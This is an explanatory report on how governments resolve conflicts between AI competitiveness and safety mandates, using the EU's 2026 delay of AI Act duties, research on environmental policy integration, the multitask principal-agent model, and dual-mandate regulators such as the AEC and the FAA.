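# How governments resolve conflicts between AI competitiveness and AI safety

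## Competitiveness goals, safety mandates and policy integration

Most governments with an artificial intelligence (AI) industry want it to grow, and many have also promised to protect people from the harm AI might do. These aims conflicted in the European Union (EU) in the summer of 2026. The EU's 2024 AI Act was about to impose its main duties on companies that sell "high-risk" systems, while EU leaders were campaigning to cut the regulatory burden on European business. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those duties by a year or more.

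A competitiveness goal is a government's aim for its AI firms, investment and adoption to grow or to lead those of other countries. In its press notice *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), the European Commission, the EU's executive, described the simplification as part of an agenda "to boost Europe's competitiveness". In the EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026), Arba Kokalari, a centre-right politician who negotiated the text for the European Parliament, spoke of what Europe needs to "become an AI continent".

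A safety mandate is a legal duty, agency mission or official commitment to prevent harm from AI systems. These three kinds of mandate differ in who must act to weaken them.

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are statutory duties that bind firms. Changing their starting date required a public process in which the Commission had to propose a law and both the Parliament and the Council, where the member governments vote, had to approve it.

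An agency's mission binds a public body. The EU's AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises, among other things, AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A mission like this can shrink without a legislative vote if the agency's budget is cut or its new head has other interests.

In a voluntary testing arrangement, a developer lets a government body examine its model, often before release, though the law doesn't require it. Either side can end the arrangement, and outsiders may never find out.

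Safety is often a secondary goal for a ministry or agency, meaning that the body's main purpose, budget and reputation depend on something else. An economy ministry that is also responsible for AI safety is in this position, as is a roads department instructed to protect wetlands. Subordination occurs when the secondary goal gives way to the main one in a conflict, whether or not anyone openly decides this.

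Governments often leave conflicts between goals such as AI competitiveness and safety unresolved. Persson's *Environmental Policy Integration* (2004) describes how Sweden adopted fifteen national environmental objectives while its government set no general order of priority between them and its other goals. Administrators were left to deal with the conflicts, and sometimes a single civil servant settled them.

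Observers disagree about whether the EU subordinated safety in 2026. In the preamble to the new regulation, lawmakers attributed the changes to late technical standards and member states' delays in setting up national authorities, and said they were easing compliance "without reducing the level of protection". DW, the German broadcaster, called the rules "watered-down". Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought the changes more cosmetic than real, and objected that they allowed more time without fixing a law that demanded too much. According to Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, industry found the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups thought it went too far. Such labels are hard to compare across countries, so it is easier to look at what each government did to its safety mandate.

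### Six ways a safety mandate yields

A government can delay a safety mandate, narrow its scope, make it voluntary, leave it without money or staff, move it to another body, or keep it from public view. The EU's regulation of July 2026 illustrates most of these options because it changed many parts of one law.

Delay is the most straightforward way for governments to relax safety rules in favour of competitiveness. The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in fields such as employment and border control from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as lifts and toys to 2 August 2028. Although delay leaves the duties themselves unchanged, it has a lasting effect. Under the Act's grace period, a firm may go on selling a type of system that reached the market before the rules applied, with no new obligations, as long as the design stays the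 same. A longer delay therefore allows more systems to qualify for this exemption.

Governments can narrow a safety law by changing its definitions. Under the AI Act, whether a system counts as high-risk often depends on whether it is a "safety component" of a product. The new wording excludes AI systems whose only purpose is to assist users, improve performance or add convenience, and the provider's own statement determines that purpose. The lawmakers argued that the old definition covered systems whose risks did not justify including them. They may be right, in which case the change removes little protection. It sacrifices safety for competitiveness only if the excluded systems can cause the harm that the law was meant to prevent.

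Governments can loosen a mandate without replacing it with a voluntary code of conduct. Companies that make or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff understood it sufficiently, but now they only have to take measures to support that understanding. The Commission also gave up its power to prescribe a single template for the plans providers use to monitor high-risk systems after sale. It will publish a voluntary template instead, but providers must still monitor their systems.

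Underfunding or understaffing a mandate hardly shows in legal texts, because it happens in budgets. The lawmakers did write in the preamble that the Commission "should allocate adequate human, financial and technical resources" to the AI Office, but without prejudice to the budgetary procedure. That leaves the actual sum to a later negotiation in which the AI Office competes with everything else the EU pays for.

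Moving a mandate to another body, or into another body of law, is the most ambiguous of the six approaches. Most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to AI in machinery. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent requirements under the EU's separate machinery regulation. If it writes them well, no protection will be lost. The same lawmakers also moved work to the AI Office by widening its exclusive power to supervise systems built on a general-purpose model when both come from the same corporate group. A transfer has to be judged by whether the receiving side has the necessary powers and expertise, and a reason of its own to use them.

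Keeping a mandate from public view is a risk mainly in testing. If a government institute finds a dangerous flaw in a model and tells only the developer and a minister, it has in a sense done its job, but nobody else can tell whether the finding changed anything. To outsiders, a test that led to no action looks the same as a test that found no problem. Secrecy also makes the other five ways harder to detect.

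### The origins of environmental policy integration

Governments have tried before to add a new public aim to the work of departments that existed for other purposes. *Policy Integration*, by Runhaar, Wilk and colleagues, defines environmental policy integration as building environmental aims into other policies, such as energy, transport and farming, instead of pursuing them through environmental policy alone. Town planners had worried about integration for about a century, but one of the first formal mechanisms for integrating environmental aims came from the United States.

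*The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, as amended* (1969) directed all U.S. federal agencies to apply its environmental policy "to the fullest extent possible". Section 102 requires the responsible agency to prepare a detailed statement of the likely effects before taking "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". The agency must also consider alternatives and consult other agencies that have environmental expertise. For example, an agency that wants to build a dam has to describe in writing how the dam will affect the river and what else it could build, but it may still build the dam afterward.

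According to the Administrative Conference of the United States guide *National Environmental Policy Act*, the act was the first federal statute to use an impact statement, and its purpose was to make agencies weigh environmental effects "in an open and public" way. Few people in Congress seem to have foreseen its reach. The Environmental Law Reporter (1972) reported that the Senate passed the bill by voice vote on 10 July 1969, after a single day of hearings. Many other countries later adopted environmental impact assessments.

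The theory behind the idea came in 1987 from the World Commission on Environment and Development, a United Nations commission led by Gro Harlem Brundtland, the prime minister of Norway. The final chapter of its report, *Our Common Future, Chapter 12*, treated "Getting at the Sources" of damage and "Dealing With the Effects" as separate tasks. The commission argued that because environmental and economic officials worked in different organisations, economic officials could cause damage that only environmental officials had to worry about. It wanted the central economic agencies, and the agencies for sectors such as energy, to become "directly responsible and fully accountable" for the ecological soundness of their own policies and budgets. Persson quotes the commission as also wanting environmental regulators "maintained and even strengthened".

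The EU went furthest in writing environmental policy integration into law. The Single European Act of 1986 gave the principle legal force, according to the Institute for European Environmental Policy's *Environmental policy integration in the EU* (2012). The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 strengthened it by stating that environmental protection requirements "must be integrated" into other Community policies. The Amsterdam Treaty of 1997 moved the duty to a more prominent position as Article 6, extended it to all policies and tied it to sustainable development. The duty is now in Article 11 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, according to a consultation paper on nidirect, the Northern Ireland government's website.

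Practice lagged far behind the treaty's principle of environmental integration. In a 1994 review, the Commission admitted to "a lack of willingness" to integrate environmental concerns into other work. This was partly because the treaty left it unclear whether "other Community policies" meant all of them or only some, and whether the Community or the member states had to act. The Institute for European Environmental Policy found that little happened outside the Commission's environment department until 1998, twelve years after the principle entered the treaty. A secondary goal can therefore have the highest legal status and still have almost no effect on the departments it is supposed to bind.

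### How much weight the added goal gets

None of these texts settled what should happen when the environment and the economy conflict and no compromise serves both. In a 2003 article that has framed the debate since, Lafferty and Hovden, two researchers in Norway, argued that integration, properly understood, implies a "revision of the traditional hierarchy of policy objectives". In their definition, environmental aims guide every stage of policy-making in other fields. Policy-makers also combine the expected environmental consequences into an overall evaluation, and where a contradiction remains, they give the environmental aim priority over the sector's own. Lafferty and Hovden called this "principled priority".

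Others had proposed a milder form of integration, which meant removing contradictions between policies and finding measures that benefit both sides. According to Persson, Lafferty replied that this describes any competent policy-making. A search for mutual benefits can also obscure the fact that environmental policy often hurts particular interests. Lafferty's positive argument was that a government can make up for a lost year of growth, whereas some damage to the systems that support life is permanent, so it makes no sense to balance such damage against ordinary political goals. Anyone who wants the same standing for AI safety would have to show that some harms from AI are irreversible in the same way.

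Even defenders of principled priority accept a limit on it, because environmental aims are subject to democratic decisions like any others, and voters may choose differently. According to Runhaar and colleagues, Knudsen and Lafferty later explained that the phrase cannot mean absolute priority. It means a guarantee that governments will make every effort to assess the effects of their policies and to minimise those that carry unacceptable risks.

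Arild Underdal, who wrote about marine policy in 1980, argued that integration takes time and money and reduces local control, so governments should pursue it only while the benefits of each further step outweigh the drawbacks. Cairney's *Why perfect policy coherence is unattainable (and may be ill-advised)* starts from an ideal in which solving one problem is the highest strategic priority and attention to it never slackens. Real governments face many problems, each with advocates who want it to come first. If these writers are right, sometimes overriding a secondary goal does not prove that an institution is broken. Overriding it nearly every time, or never considering it, would be stronger evidence.

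The simpler of the literature's two measures of policy integration separates weak from strong. Under weak integration, decision-makers must consider the environment and weigh it against other aims, but their decision need not reflect it. Strong integration requires the resulting policy to reflect the environmental priority. For AI, integration would be weak if a ministry had to consult a safety institute before approving a subsidy, and strong if the ministry could not subsidise a system that failed the institute's tests.

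Runhaar and colleagues trace the finer scale's three degrees to Lafferty and Hovden. The right-hand column below applies them to an imaginary national plan for AI growth.

| Degree | Standing of the added goal | In a national AI growth plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordination | Other policies avoid contradicting it, or compensate for damage to it | Officials strike out subsidies that would reward firms for ignoring existing safety rules |
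| Harmonisation | Equal to the sector's own goals | Ministers weigh safety and growth on the same terms and look for measures that serve both |
| Prioritisation | Ahead of the sector's goals at every stage | Ministers fix the safety conditions, then plan the growth that fits within them |

Runhaar and colleagues use the scale descriptively and do not assume that prioritisation is always the best result. They also distinguish outputs, such as a law or a plan, from outcomes, meaning what people then did and what changed. A policy can rank high on the scale by its output and low by its outcome, as the early EU treaty duty did.

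### Why the environment is a useful comparison

The politics of AI safety are lopsided in much the same way as environmental politics. The benefit of preventing an accident is spread thinly over many people, most of whom will not know they received it, and it may arrive years later. The cost falls immediately on a fairly small number of firms that can calculate it. Persson draws on work by Hertin and Berkhout, who saw the same asymmetry in European environmental policy, where polluters had strong economic motives and well-established advocacy groups with good access to politicians, while environmental interests were dispersed, long-term and less well represented. Kiprinform's *EU reaches tentative deal to simplify AI Act* likewise traces the drive to simplify the Act to companies' complaints that red tape and overlapping rules hurt their ability to compete with American and Asian rivals.

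The EU's July 2026 regulation loosened parts of the AI Act but also tightened it by prohibiting AI systems that produce sexual images of children or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. These systems harm specific people, and the harm is immediate. One case proves little, but it is what one would expect if safety rules are hard to adopt largely because their benefits are diffuse.

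Both problems also involve several ministries. Environmental damage comes from energy, transport and farming, whose departments each have their own purpose and clients. The AI Act's high-risk fields include education, employment, critical infrastructure and migration, whose departments long predate concern about AI. Hertin and Berkhout observed that, as a result of such divisions, environment departments tended to join the drafting of other departments' policies after the main choices had been made, so their concerns looked like restrictions and costs.

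The comparison has limits, which are examined later, but its great advantage is that environmental policy has a long record. Runhaar and colleagues gathered 97 cases of governments trying to build environmental aims into other policies, drawn from 70 empirical papers.

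## How often environmental goals have held against economic ones

Runhaar and colleagues found their cases by searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, in August 2017. Their search for "environmental policy integration" and three related terms, such as "environmental mainstreaming", returned 154 articles. Seventy of these reported evidence about actual policies. The team excluded 32 that dealt only with concepts or norms and 38 that had little to do with the subject, and they could not obtain the other 14.

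A case was a distinct practice, such as the efforts of a country or region, or a single policy like the EU's Common Agricultural Policy. Some papers therefore contained several cases. Energy came up in 37 cases, and transport and agriculture in 31 each. Fifty-seven cases were set in national governments.

For every case, the team recorded the outputs, the outcomes, the instruments governments used, and the factors that helped or hindered. They also graded the degree of integration as coordination, harmonisation or prioritisation. Some grades are judgement calls, because the team had to translate other researchers' descriptions into these categories.

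### Plans and practice

In 94 of the 97 cases, the attempt produced something on paper, but the studies reported outcomes in practice for only 21.

Most of the outputs were weak. In 38 of the 94 cases (40 per cent), the policy did not reach even coordination, the lowest degree. Another 34 (36 per cent) reached only coordination, and nine could not be graded because the papers gave too little information. Twelve cases reached harmonisation and one reached prioritisation, so the environment had at least equal standing in 13 of the 85 cases that the team could grade (15 per cent).

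The count of 21 outcomes is probably too low, though nobody knows by how much. The papers reported no outcome in 43 cases, and in another 31 the researchers do not seem to have studied outcomes. Excluding those 31 raises the share of cases with a reported outcome from 22 per cent (21 of 94) to a third (21 of 63). If all 31 had led to action, which is a generous assumption, the share would be 55 per cent.

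Individual studies give some idea of how a policy weakens as it is put into practice. Revell, quoted by Runhaar and colleagues, described the integration of environmental goals into British transport policy as "progressively watered down from policy formulation to implementation". Storbjörk and colleagues studied regional development projects, for which there was no ready definition of "environmentally positive". Businesses often used their own, ticking a box on the application form to declare their project good for environmental sustainability. Both policies kept the environmental goal but lacked instructions specific enough for officials to apply.

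Economic objectives often prevailed when they conflicted with environmental ones. A review by Runhaar and colleagues cites six studies that found this, on subjects including hydropower, tourism and the EU's sports policy. In another study, municipalities undermined nature policy to satisfy landowners. Schout and Jordan found that the European Commission's sector departments kept to their own objectives even though the law required them to integrate environmental ones. These findings are the review's most direct evidence that environmental goals were subordinated to others, but they are qualitative. Runhaar and colleagues didn't count how many of their 97 cases involved a real conflict, or which objective prevailed in each.

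### Which instruments went with outcomes

The team sorted the instruments into seven kinds. Managerial and procedural instruments include reporting duties, monitoring, checklists and impact assessments. *State of Play Review of Environmental Policy Integration Literature* (Mullally and Dunphy, 2015) lists interdepartmental working groups, liaison officers and environmental units inside other ministries as examples of organisational instruments. Legal provisions are general duties in a constitution, treaty or statute, and regulatory instruments are rules that a higher authority imposes. Communicative instruments include guidance and training workshops. Economic instruments include subsidies and tradable permits, and voluntary instruments include schemes that farmers start themselves.

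The table below gives Runhaar and colleagues' counts and percentages calculated from them. The last column shows the share of cases with an outcome among those that did not use the instrument at all.

| Kind of instrument | Cases with an output | Of these, with an outcome | Share with an outcome | Share in cases without the instrument |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Managerial and procedural | 24 | 10 | 42% | 16% |
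| Voluntary | 14 | 5 | 36% | 20% |
| Organisational | 47 | 14 | 30% | 15% |
| Economic | 25 | 6 | 24% | 22% |
| Communicative | 47 | 11 | 23% | 21% |
| Legal provisions | 46 | 8 | 17% | 27% |
| Regulatory | 64 | 10 | 16% | 37% |

Governments relied most on regulation, which had the poorest record. It appeared in about two-thirds of the cases, while procedures appeared in about a quarter. A plausible explanation for regulation's poor record is that a legal duty to consider the environment changes little in a transport official's daily work, whereas a checklist or a reporting deadline changes what the official has to do before a project can go ahead. Runhaar and colleagues suspect that many of the available procedural tools, often designed by a higher level of government, were too impractical to become routine.

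Laws can help environmental aims. The team suggests that formal requirements and legal provisions matter more for getting an aim into a policy than for carrying it out later. A legal duty may also give an environment ministry the authority to demand reports.

Procedures may have scored high for reasons other than working better. Monitoring creates records, which make researchers more likely to find an outcome to write about. Governments that already intend to act may also be more likely to set up monitoring. The numbers are also small, and if three of the ten procedural successes had gone the other way, procedures would have scored 29 per cent, about level with organisational instruments.

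It is also nearly impossible to separate the effects of the instruments, because the average case combined almost three kinds. The single case of prioritisation used regulatory, economic, communicative, organisational and procedural instruments together. Still, using more kinds doesn't seem to explain success, since cases with an outcome used 3.0 on average and those without used 2.8.

Integration of environmental goals across ministries showed up more often in policies than in reported outcomes. Of the 13 cases that relied only on this approach, eight reached at least coordination in their policies, but only one had a reported outcome. Outcomes were reported for seven of 36 efforts that worked between levels of government, and for 13 of 41 that combined the two approaches or brought in firms and citizens' groups. Runhaar and colleagues could not tell whether the combination helped or simply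 reflected more effort, though they thought effort the more likely explanation.

An earlier review of efforts to build climate adaptation into other policies gives another reason for caution about the ranking, because it found top-down instruments more important than this review did. The team guesses that the right instrument depends partly on the objective. If the ranking changes between two environmental goals, it may well change again for AI safety.

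### What helped and what got in the way

Among the 21 cases with outcomes, the most common enabling factor was cooperation with private actors, which the team found in 13, followed by political commitment in 11. In ten cases, advocates helped by framing the environmental problem as linked to the sector's own objectives, and in nine the participants had learned from experience.

In the 74 cases without a reported outcome, organisational structures, routines and practices were a barrier in 44, conflicting interests in 40, and a lack of knowledge or guidance in 38. Typical organisational problems were a lack of long-term targets, no requirement to report whether a plan had been carried out, and ministries that refused to change their procedures. The missing knowledge was often basic, such as how a farming or transport policy affected the environment.

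These barriers need different remedies. A government can train officials or rewrite a checklist within a year or two. Conflicting interests are harder to resolve, because a department that loses money or allies by protecting the environment will still lose them after its officials are trained. Many cases had more than one barrier, so we cannot tell from the counts how often better procedures alone would have been enough.

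The counts of enabling factors don't show whether political commitment makes success more likely, because they leave out how often it was present in the failures. Eleven of the 21 successes had it, but if 40 of the 74 other cases did too, it would have made almost no difference. Runhaar and colleagues found a similar pattern among the policies that reached at least coordination on paper, but they don't report how common each enabling factor was in the cases that failed.

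Lafferty distrusted linking an environmental aim to the sector's own goals, because a search for mutual benefits can hide real losses for someone. The finding suggests that this approach helps governments carry out policies, but leaves open whether it protects the environment when no mutual benefit exists. Cooperation with private firms raises a similar doubt, since a government can make a policy easier to carry out by asking less of the firms. Only seven of the 21 cases with outcomes included enough information to tell how much integration the policy had achieved.

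Mullally and Dunphy summarise a broader list by Stead and Meijers, who sorted the influences on integration into five groups: political, organisational, financial, procedural, and cultural or personal. Stead and Meijers thought that none of these could ensure or prevent integration alone. They also thought that the need for coordination between departments was growing while rigid administrative borders and strong sectoral interests were making governments less able to provide it.

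### Whom the sample leaves out

Forty-six of the 70 papers dealt only with European countries, and just two with other industrialised countries. Sweden and Norway together supplied 22 of the 97 cases. The best count available therefore includes almost nothing on the United States, Japan and South Korea, although all three are very important for AI. The treaty duty to integrate environmental aims, which is unique to the EU, may have influenced both how European governments behaved and why researchers studied them.

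The search terms also shaped the sample. Runhaar and colleagues note that integration in Canada sometimes happens under the heading of sustainable development, without anyone using the academic term. A keyword search misses these cases, and probably also misses ordinary bargaining between ministries in which an environmental concern came up once and disappeared, since nobody would have written an article about integration there.

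This could bias the results in either direction. Sweden, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom had a reputation as leaders, so the sample may make integration look more successful than it usually is. But scholars often choose a case because a government has conspicuously broken its promise, which would make integration look less successful. Several cases can also come from the same paper or the same EU policy, so the 97 cases are not all independent.

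A policy outcome doesn't necessarily mean that the environment improved. The team recorded whether policies led to measures and effects, but found that researchers had rarely studied the impact on the environment itself. To explain why, Mullally and Dunphy cite Jordan and Lenschow's argument that so many causes and instruments act on the environment that nobody can easily trace a change to any one of them. They also cite Persson's warning against treating the existence of a procedure as a proxy for better environmental decisions.

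### Other reviews

Comparing countries avoids some of the problems of collecting published cases. In a chapter of *Innovation in Environmental Policy* (2008), Klaus Jacob, Axel Volkery and Andrea Lenschow compared the instruments used in 30 member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies. They found that governments preferred soft and symbolic action to structures that would significantly change administrative routines or the balance of power between interests. In an earlier paper, Jacob and Volkery noted that the new strategies and institutions often relied on governments regulating themselves, which would leave an energy ministry, for example, largely responsible for checking its own conduct.

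The OECD comparison covers what governments set up, with little on what happened afterwards. Governments across the rich world seem to have commonly preferred instruments that leave existing routines unchanged. This makes it less likely that Runhaar and colleagues got their results because they happened to study European cases where governments made unusually weak efforts.

Academic interest in environmental policy integration took off in the 1990s. Jordan and Lenschow (2010) reviewed the field in *Policy paper environmental policy integration* and found widespread political commitment to integration, especially in industrialised states, but deep disagreement about how to apply it. Practice appeared to lag well behind the aspirations, though they called the evidence for this widely held view "rather fragmented". They also saw few best practices that one country could easily adopt from another,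 and judged knowledge about outcomes to be "very sparse indeed". The later count of 97 cases made the evidence less fragmented but did not fix the shortage of outcome data.

Jordan and Lenschow also saw support for integration rise and fall with the party in power. They linked some of its decline in Europe, including the fading of an EU programme for greening sector policies in the early 2000s, to the shift from centre-left to centre-right governments, according to Mullally and Dunphy. A count of policies at a single moment can't show these changes, because a policy graded as harmonisation one year may merit a lower grade after the next election.

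The most useful newer review, *Mainstreaming biodiversity targets into sectoral policies and plans* (Runhaar, Pröbstl and colleagues, 2024), coded 46 cases from 43 papers and again found low levels of integration. Only 13 per cent of the cases had a specific and measurable biodiversity target. Another 41 per cent mentioned a target in general terms, and the papers were unclear or gave no information about the remaining 46 per cent. Policies often lacked enough money or staff.

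The biodiversity team examined whether governments changed the policies that cause the damage, which the earlier grades capture only roughly. In farming, both the EU and the Netherlands added conservation schemes while keeping the main policy that sustains or encourages intensive agriculture, a major cause of biodiversity loss. Such a government can truthfully report that it has a biodiversity policy with its own rules and budget, even though it spends more on activities that harm biodiversity. Runhaar and colleagues therefore measured the weight given to biodiversity by comparing its funding with funding for those activities. Anyone with access to a government's accounts could apply the same test to AI.

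They concluded that governments should assign "less voluntary responsibilities" for biodiversity. Legal provisions and regulation ranked last on outcomes in the 2020 review, but the two findings can both be right. The 2020 review puts vague constitutional clauses in the same category as detailed statutory duties, and the vague clauses may have lowered the average. This can't be confirmed from either review, because neither separates duties by how precise or enforceable they are.

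Research on other attempts to make departments work together does not fill the gap in evidence on how often environmental goals have held against economic ones. Aoki, Tay and Rawat (2024), in *Whole-of-government and joined-up government*, reviewed studies from over 200 journals and found that few researchers had tested hypotheses on large numbers of cases. *Policymaking integration, policy coherence, and whole-of-government approaches* (2025), a review of the advice that policymakers receive, describes the pursuit of such coordination as "the ultimate gap between aspiration and reality".

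### Using the counts as base rates

The review of environmental cases gives no good estimate of how likely a government is to produce a plan after announcing that its economy ministry must take AI safety into account in industrial policy. Ninety-seven per cent of the cases had an output, but researchers tend to write about integration after a government has adopted a strategy or a law, so promises that never got as far as a document are unlikely to be in the sample.

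The numbers are more useful once a plan exists. A reasonable starting estimate is that between a fifth and a third of such plans will lead to documented measures, though the share that lead to action may be somewhat higher because some action goes unstudied. A plan would have about a 15 per cent chance of giving safety equal standing with growth. It would be very unlikely to put safety first, but one case in 85 is too few for a precise estimate. Even if the 85 were a random sample, the true rate could be as high as about 6 per cent.

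These estimates are starting points, and the details of a plan should change them a lot. A plan that names a responsible official, sets a reporting date and comes with staff should get a higher estimate than one that only mentions "safe and trustworthy AI" in its introduction, though how much higher is guesswork. The evidence for raising the estimate comes mainly from the instrument counts and the barriers, so the same doubts about cause and effect apply.

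Forecasters also can't use this record to estimate the chance that safety gives way once it conflicts with competitiveness, which is their most important question. Many of the 97 policies may never have involved a serious conflict, and a policy can be graded as harmonisation because its goals happened to be compatible. Estimating how often a secondary goal loses would require starting from a list of conflicts, but Runhaar and colleagues started from a list of attempts at integration.

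## Agencies that both promote and regulate an industry

Under a dual mandate, one agency must both promote an industry and regulate it. The conflict between growth and safety then takes place inside that agency, which has to divide its budget and staff between the two. Governments have set up such agencies for nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil, and have later split several of them or removed their duty to promote the industry. These cases show what happened to a safety goal before and after the change, which the count of 97 environmental policies could not show.

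### Why safety work loses effort

When a regulator is lax, people usually suspect capture, meaning that the agency serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. Economists have another explanation, which applies even if every official is honest and hard-working.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an employer who gives a worker several tasks and can measure some better than others. Earlier models had treated performance pay mainly as a way to make people work harder, but Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that it also affects how they divide their attention among their duties. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2016), a plain-language summary of the research behind that year's economics prize, gives the example of teachers whose pay depends on test scores. They may spend too little time on creativity and independent thinking, which are harder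 to measure.

In the model, the worker chooses how much effort t to put into each task, at a personal cost C(t). The employer sees only signals of that effort, and each signal contains some random error. The worker earns a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of the signal, and therefore chooses the efforts that maximise

α·μ(t) − C(t)

where μ(t) is the signal that those efforts produce on average. Workers dislike risk, so the employer also has to compensate them for the error. With one signal, that compensation is ½rα²σ², where r measures the worker's dislike of risk and σ² the size of the error. Paying a high rate for a badly measured task is therefore expensive, and employers keep the rate low. If the worker's cost depends only on total effort, attention then drifts to the tasks with higher rates. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that the employer should often weaken the reward for the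 measurable task as well, and that a fixed wage is sometimes best.

Politicians can reward or punish a government agency by changing its budget or powers and by summoning its head to hearings. They can easily count the results of promotion, such as licences issued or barrels of oil produced, but successful safety work mostly prevents accidents, which are hard to count when they don't happen.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an office has 100 staff-days to divide between promotion (p days) and safety (s days), and wants to maximise its minister's approval, which equals √p + q√s. The square roots mean that each extra day on a task adds less approval than the day before. The number q measures how visible safety work is to the minister, from 0 (not noticed at all) to 1 (noticed as readily as promotion).

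The office earns the most approval when one more day would earn the same approval on either task. This means 1/(2√p) = q/(2√s), so s/p = q². The last column of the table shows the benefit to the public if promotion and safety matter equally.

| Visibility of safety work (q) | Days on promotion | Days on safety | Real benefit (√p + √s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 96 | 4 | 11.8 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
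| 1 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |

Staff spend only about 4 days in 100 on safety when q is 0.2, even though nobody in this office is hostile to it and the minister may care about it as much as about growth. Because the split depends on the square of q, a modest loss of visibility greatly reduces the staff time spent on safety. Better measurement is therefore valuable, since raising q from 0.2 to 0.4 would increase the safety days from 4 to 14.

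Holmstrom and Milgrom also asked how an employer should divide many small tasks between two workers. With some extra simplifying assumptions, their model implies that each task should belong to only one person. The easily measured tasks should go into one job and the rest into the other, with strong incentives only for the first. Applied to the office, this is an argument for a separate safety body and against judging that body by how many approvals it issues.

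A separate safety body would keep its staff-days no matter how little its work was noticed, but only until its next budget was set. If the minister who sets the budgets barely notices safety work, separation moves the choice between 96 days and 4 from the agency to the minister.

### Biber's remedies

Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, applied this reasoning to US federal agencies. He argued that an agency will neglect a goal that is hard to measure and gets in the way of one that is easier to measure. But if safety work makes promotion easier, an agency that wants to promote its industry has its own reason to do that work. This may apply in part to aviation, since passengers avoid airlines they think are dangerous.

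Biber gave several reasons why agencies often don't want to measure neglected goals better, even though they would then get credit for them. Some measurements are too expensive. In the 1980s a researcher estimated that tracking one major bird species in one national forest could cost over a million dollars a year. Public agencies also tend to pay less than private firms, so they attract and motivate staff with a clear mission, which a second goal dilutes. An agency that has hired from one profession for decades may also find it hard to adopt another profession's way of thinking.

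The US Forest Service is his main example. Congress told it in 1960, and in more detail in 1976, to manage national forests for wildlife and recreation as well as timber. But its timber output kept rising into the 1980s, and it was slow to gather information on the spotted owl, which depends on old forests. Timber production fell sharply only after environmental groups won court cases over the owl, partly under the Endangered Species Act. Around the same time, the Forest Service increased its funding for wildlife research.

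Biber's remedies, with his examples and some of the drawbacks he saw, are these:

| Remedy | US example | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The legislature takes the decision back | Since 1964, only Congress can create or remove wilderness areas | Uses up the time that Congress saves by delegating |
| Split the goals between agencies | Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 | Works badly when the tasks depend on each other |
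| Change the agency's culture | Agencies hired environmental specialists to write impact statements | The specialists may have little influence on major decisions |
| Let another agency comment | Wildlife agencies comment on licences for hydropower dams | The deciding agency may be free to disregard the advice |
| Let another agency block | The wildlife service can object to projects that threaten endangered species | Lawsuits and delay |

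Biber thought the power to block was probably the most effective remedy, especially when citizens could enforce it in court. Economists and political scientists mentioned splitting agencies more often than any other remedy, but he expected it to play a limited role. He wrote that it would be "just plain silly" to have separate agencies for logging, mining, grazing and recreation on the same land, because somebody would then have to settle their disputes and would face the original problem again.

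### Nuclear power in the United States

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to continue the weapons programme, promote the private use of atomic energy, and protect the public from radiation, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's safety work. Congress had made the growth of a commercial nuclear industry an urgent national goal.

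According to the NRC, a growing number of critics in the 1960s charged that the AEC's rules on radiation, reactor safety, plant siting and environmental protection were too weak. In December 1973, after two years of public hearings, the AEC announced new requirements for emergency cooling systems, but these did not save the agency. By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted separate agencies to promote and regulate it. Supporters presumably saw that the public would trust a regulator more if it did not also have to promote the industry.

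President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. The act split the Atomic Energy Commission into the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Energy Research and Development Administration, which both opened on 19 January 1975, according to Wellock and Boyle's official history (2025). The research administration became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC was an independent five-member commission whose only task was to regulate civilian nuclear activities for public safety.

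The new mandate did not immediately change how the regulators worked. The NRC had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff, and with them many of its rules and habits. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, a presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny investigated the accident and concluded that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced the NRC's practices.

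Fifty years after the split, pressure to promote nuclear energy returned in another form. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. In 2025 President Trump ordered it to overhaul its rules and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Supporters of these changes argue that slow licensing also does harm, including by causing more pollution from other sources of power. They may well be right, but it is far easier to measure whether the NRC met a deadline than whether it prevented an accident, so the deadline shifts its incentives toward speed, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

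### Aviation and the Boeing 737 MAX

In 1958 Congress gave the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) a dual mandate to regulate air commerce for safety and to promote the development of air commerce and civil aeronautics. In May 1996 ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. According to Flying's *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*, critics said the promotional duty might be compromising safety, and Congress amended the law that October.

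Congress did not split up the FAA as it had the AEC. The title of section 401 of the 1996 Act, "Elimination of dual mandate", overstated the change. Vote Smart's *See How Your Politicians Voted* summarises the change as removing the functions related to promoting the airline industry, but the federal code as it stood in 2000, quoted by Biber, still required the head of the FAA to "encourage the development of civil aeronautics" along with the safety of air commerce.

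No passenger on a large US airline died in an accident between February 2009 and April 2018. It's hard to credit the 1996 amendment with much of this safety record, since aircraft, training and the sharing of safety data also improved, and the FAA kept its staff and most of its methods.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, new flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down after faulty readings from a single sensor. The FAA had certified the aircraft, but Boeing employees had done much of the checking on the agency's behalf.

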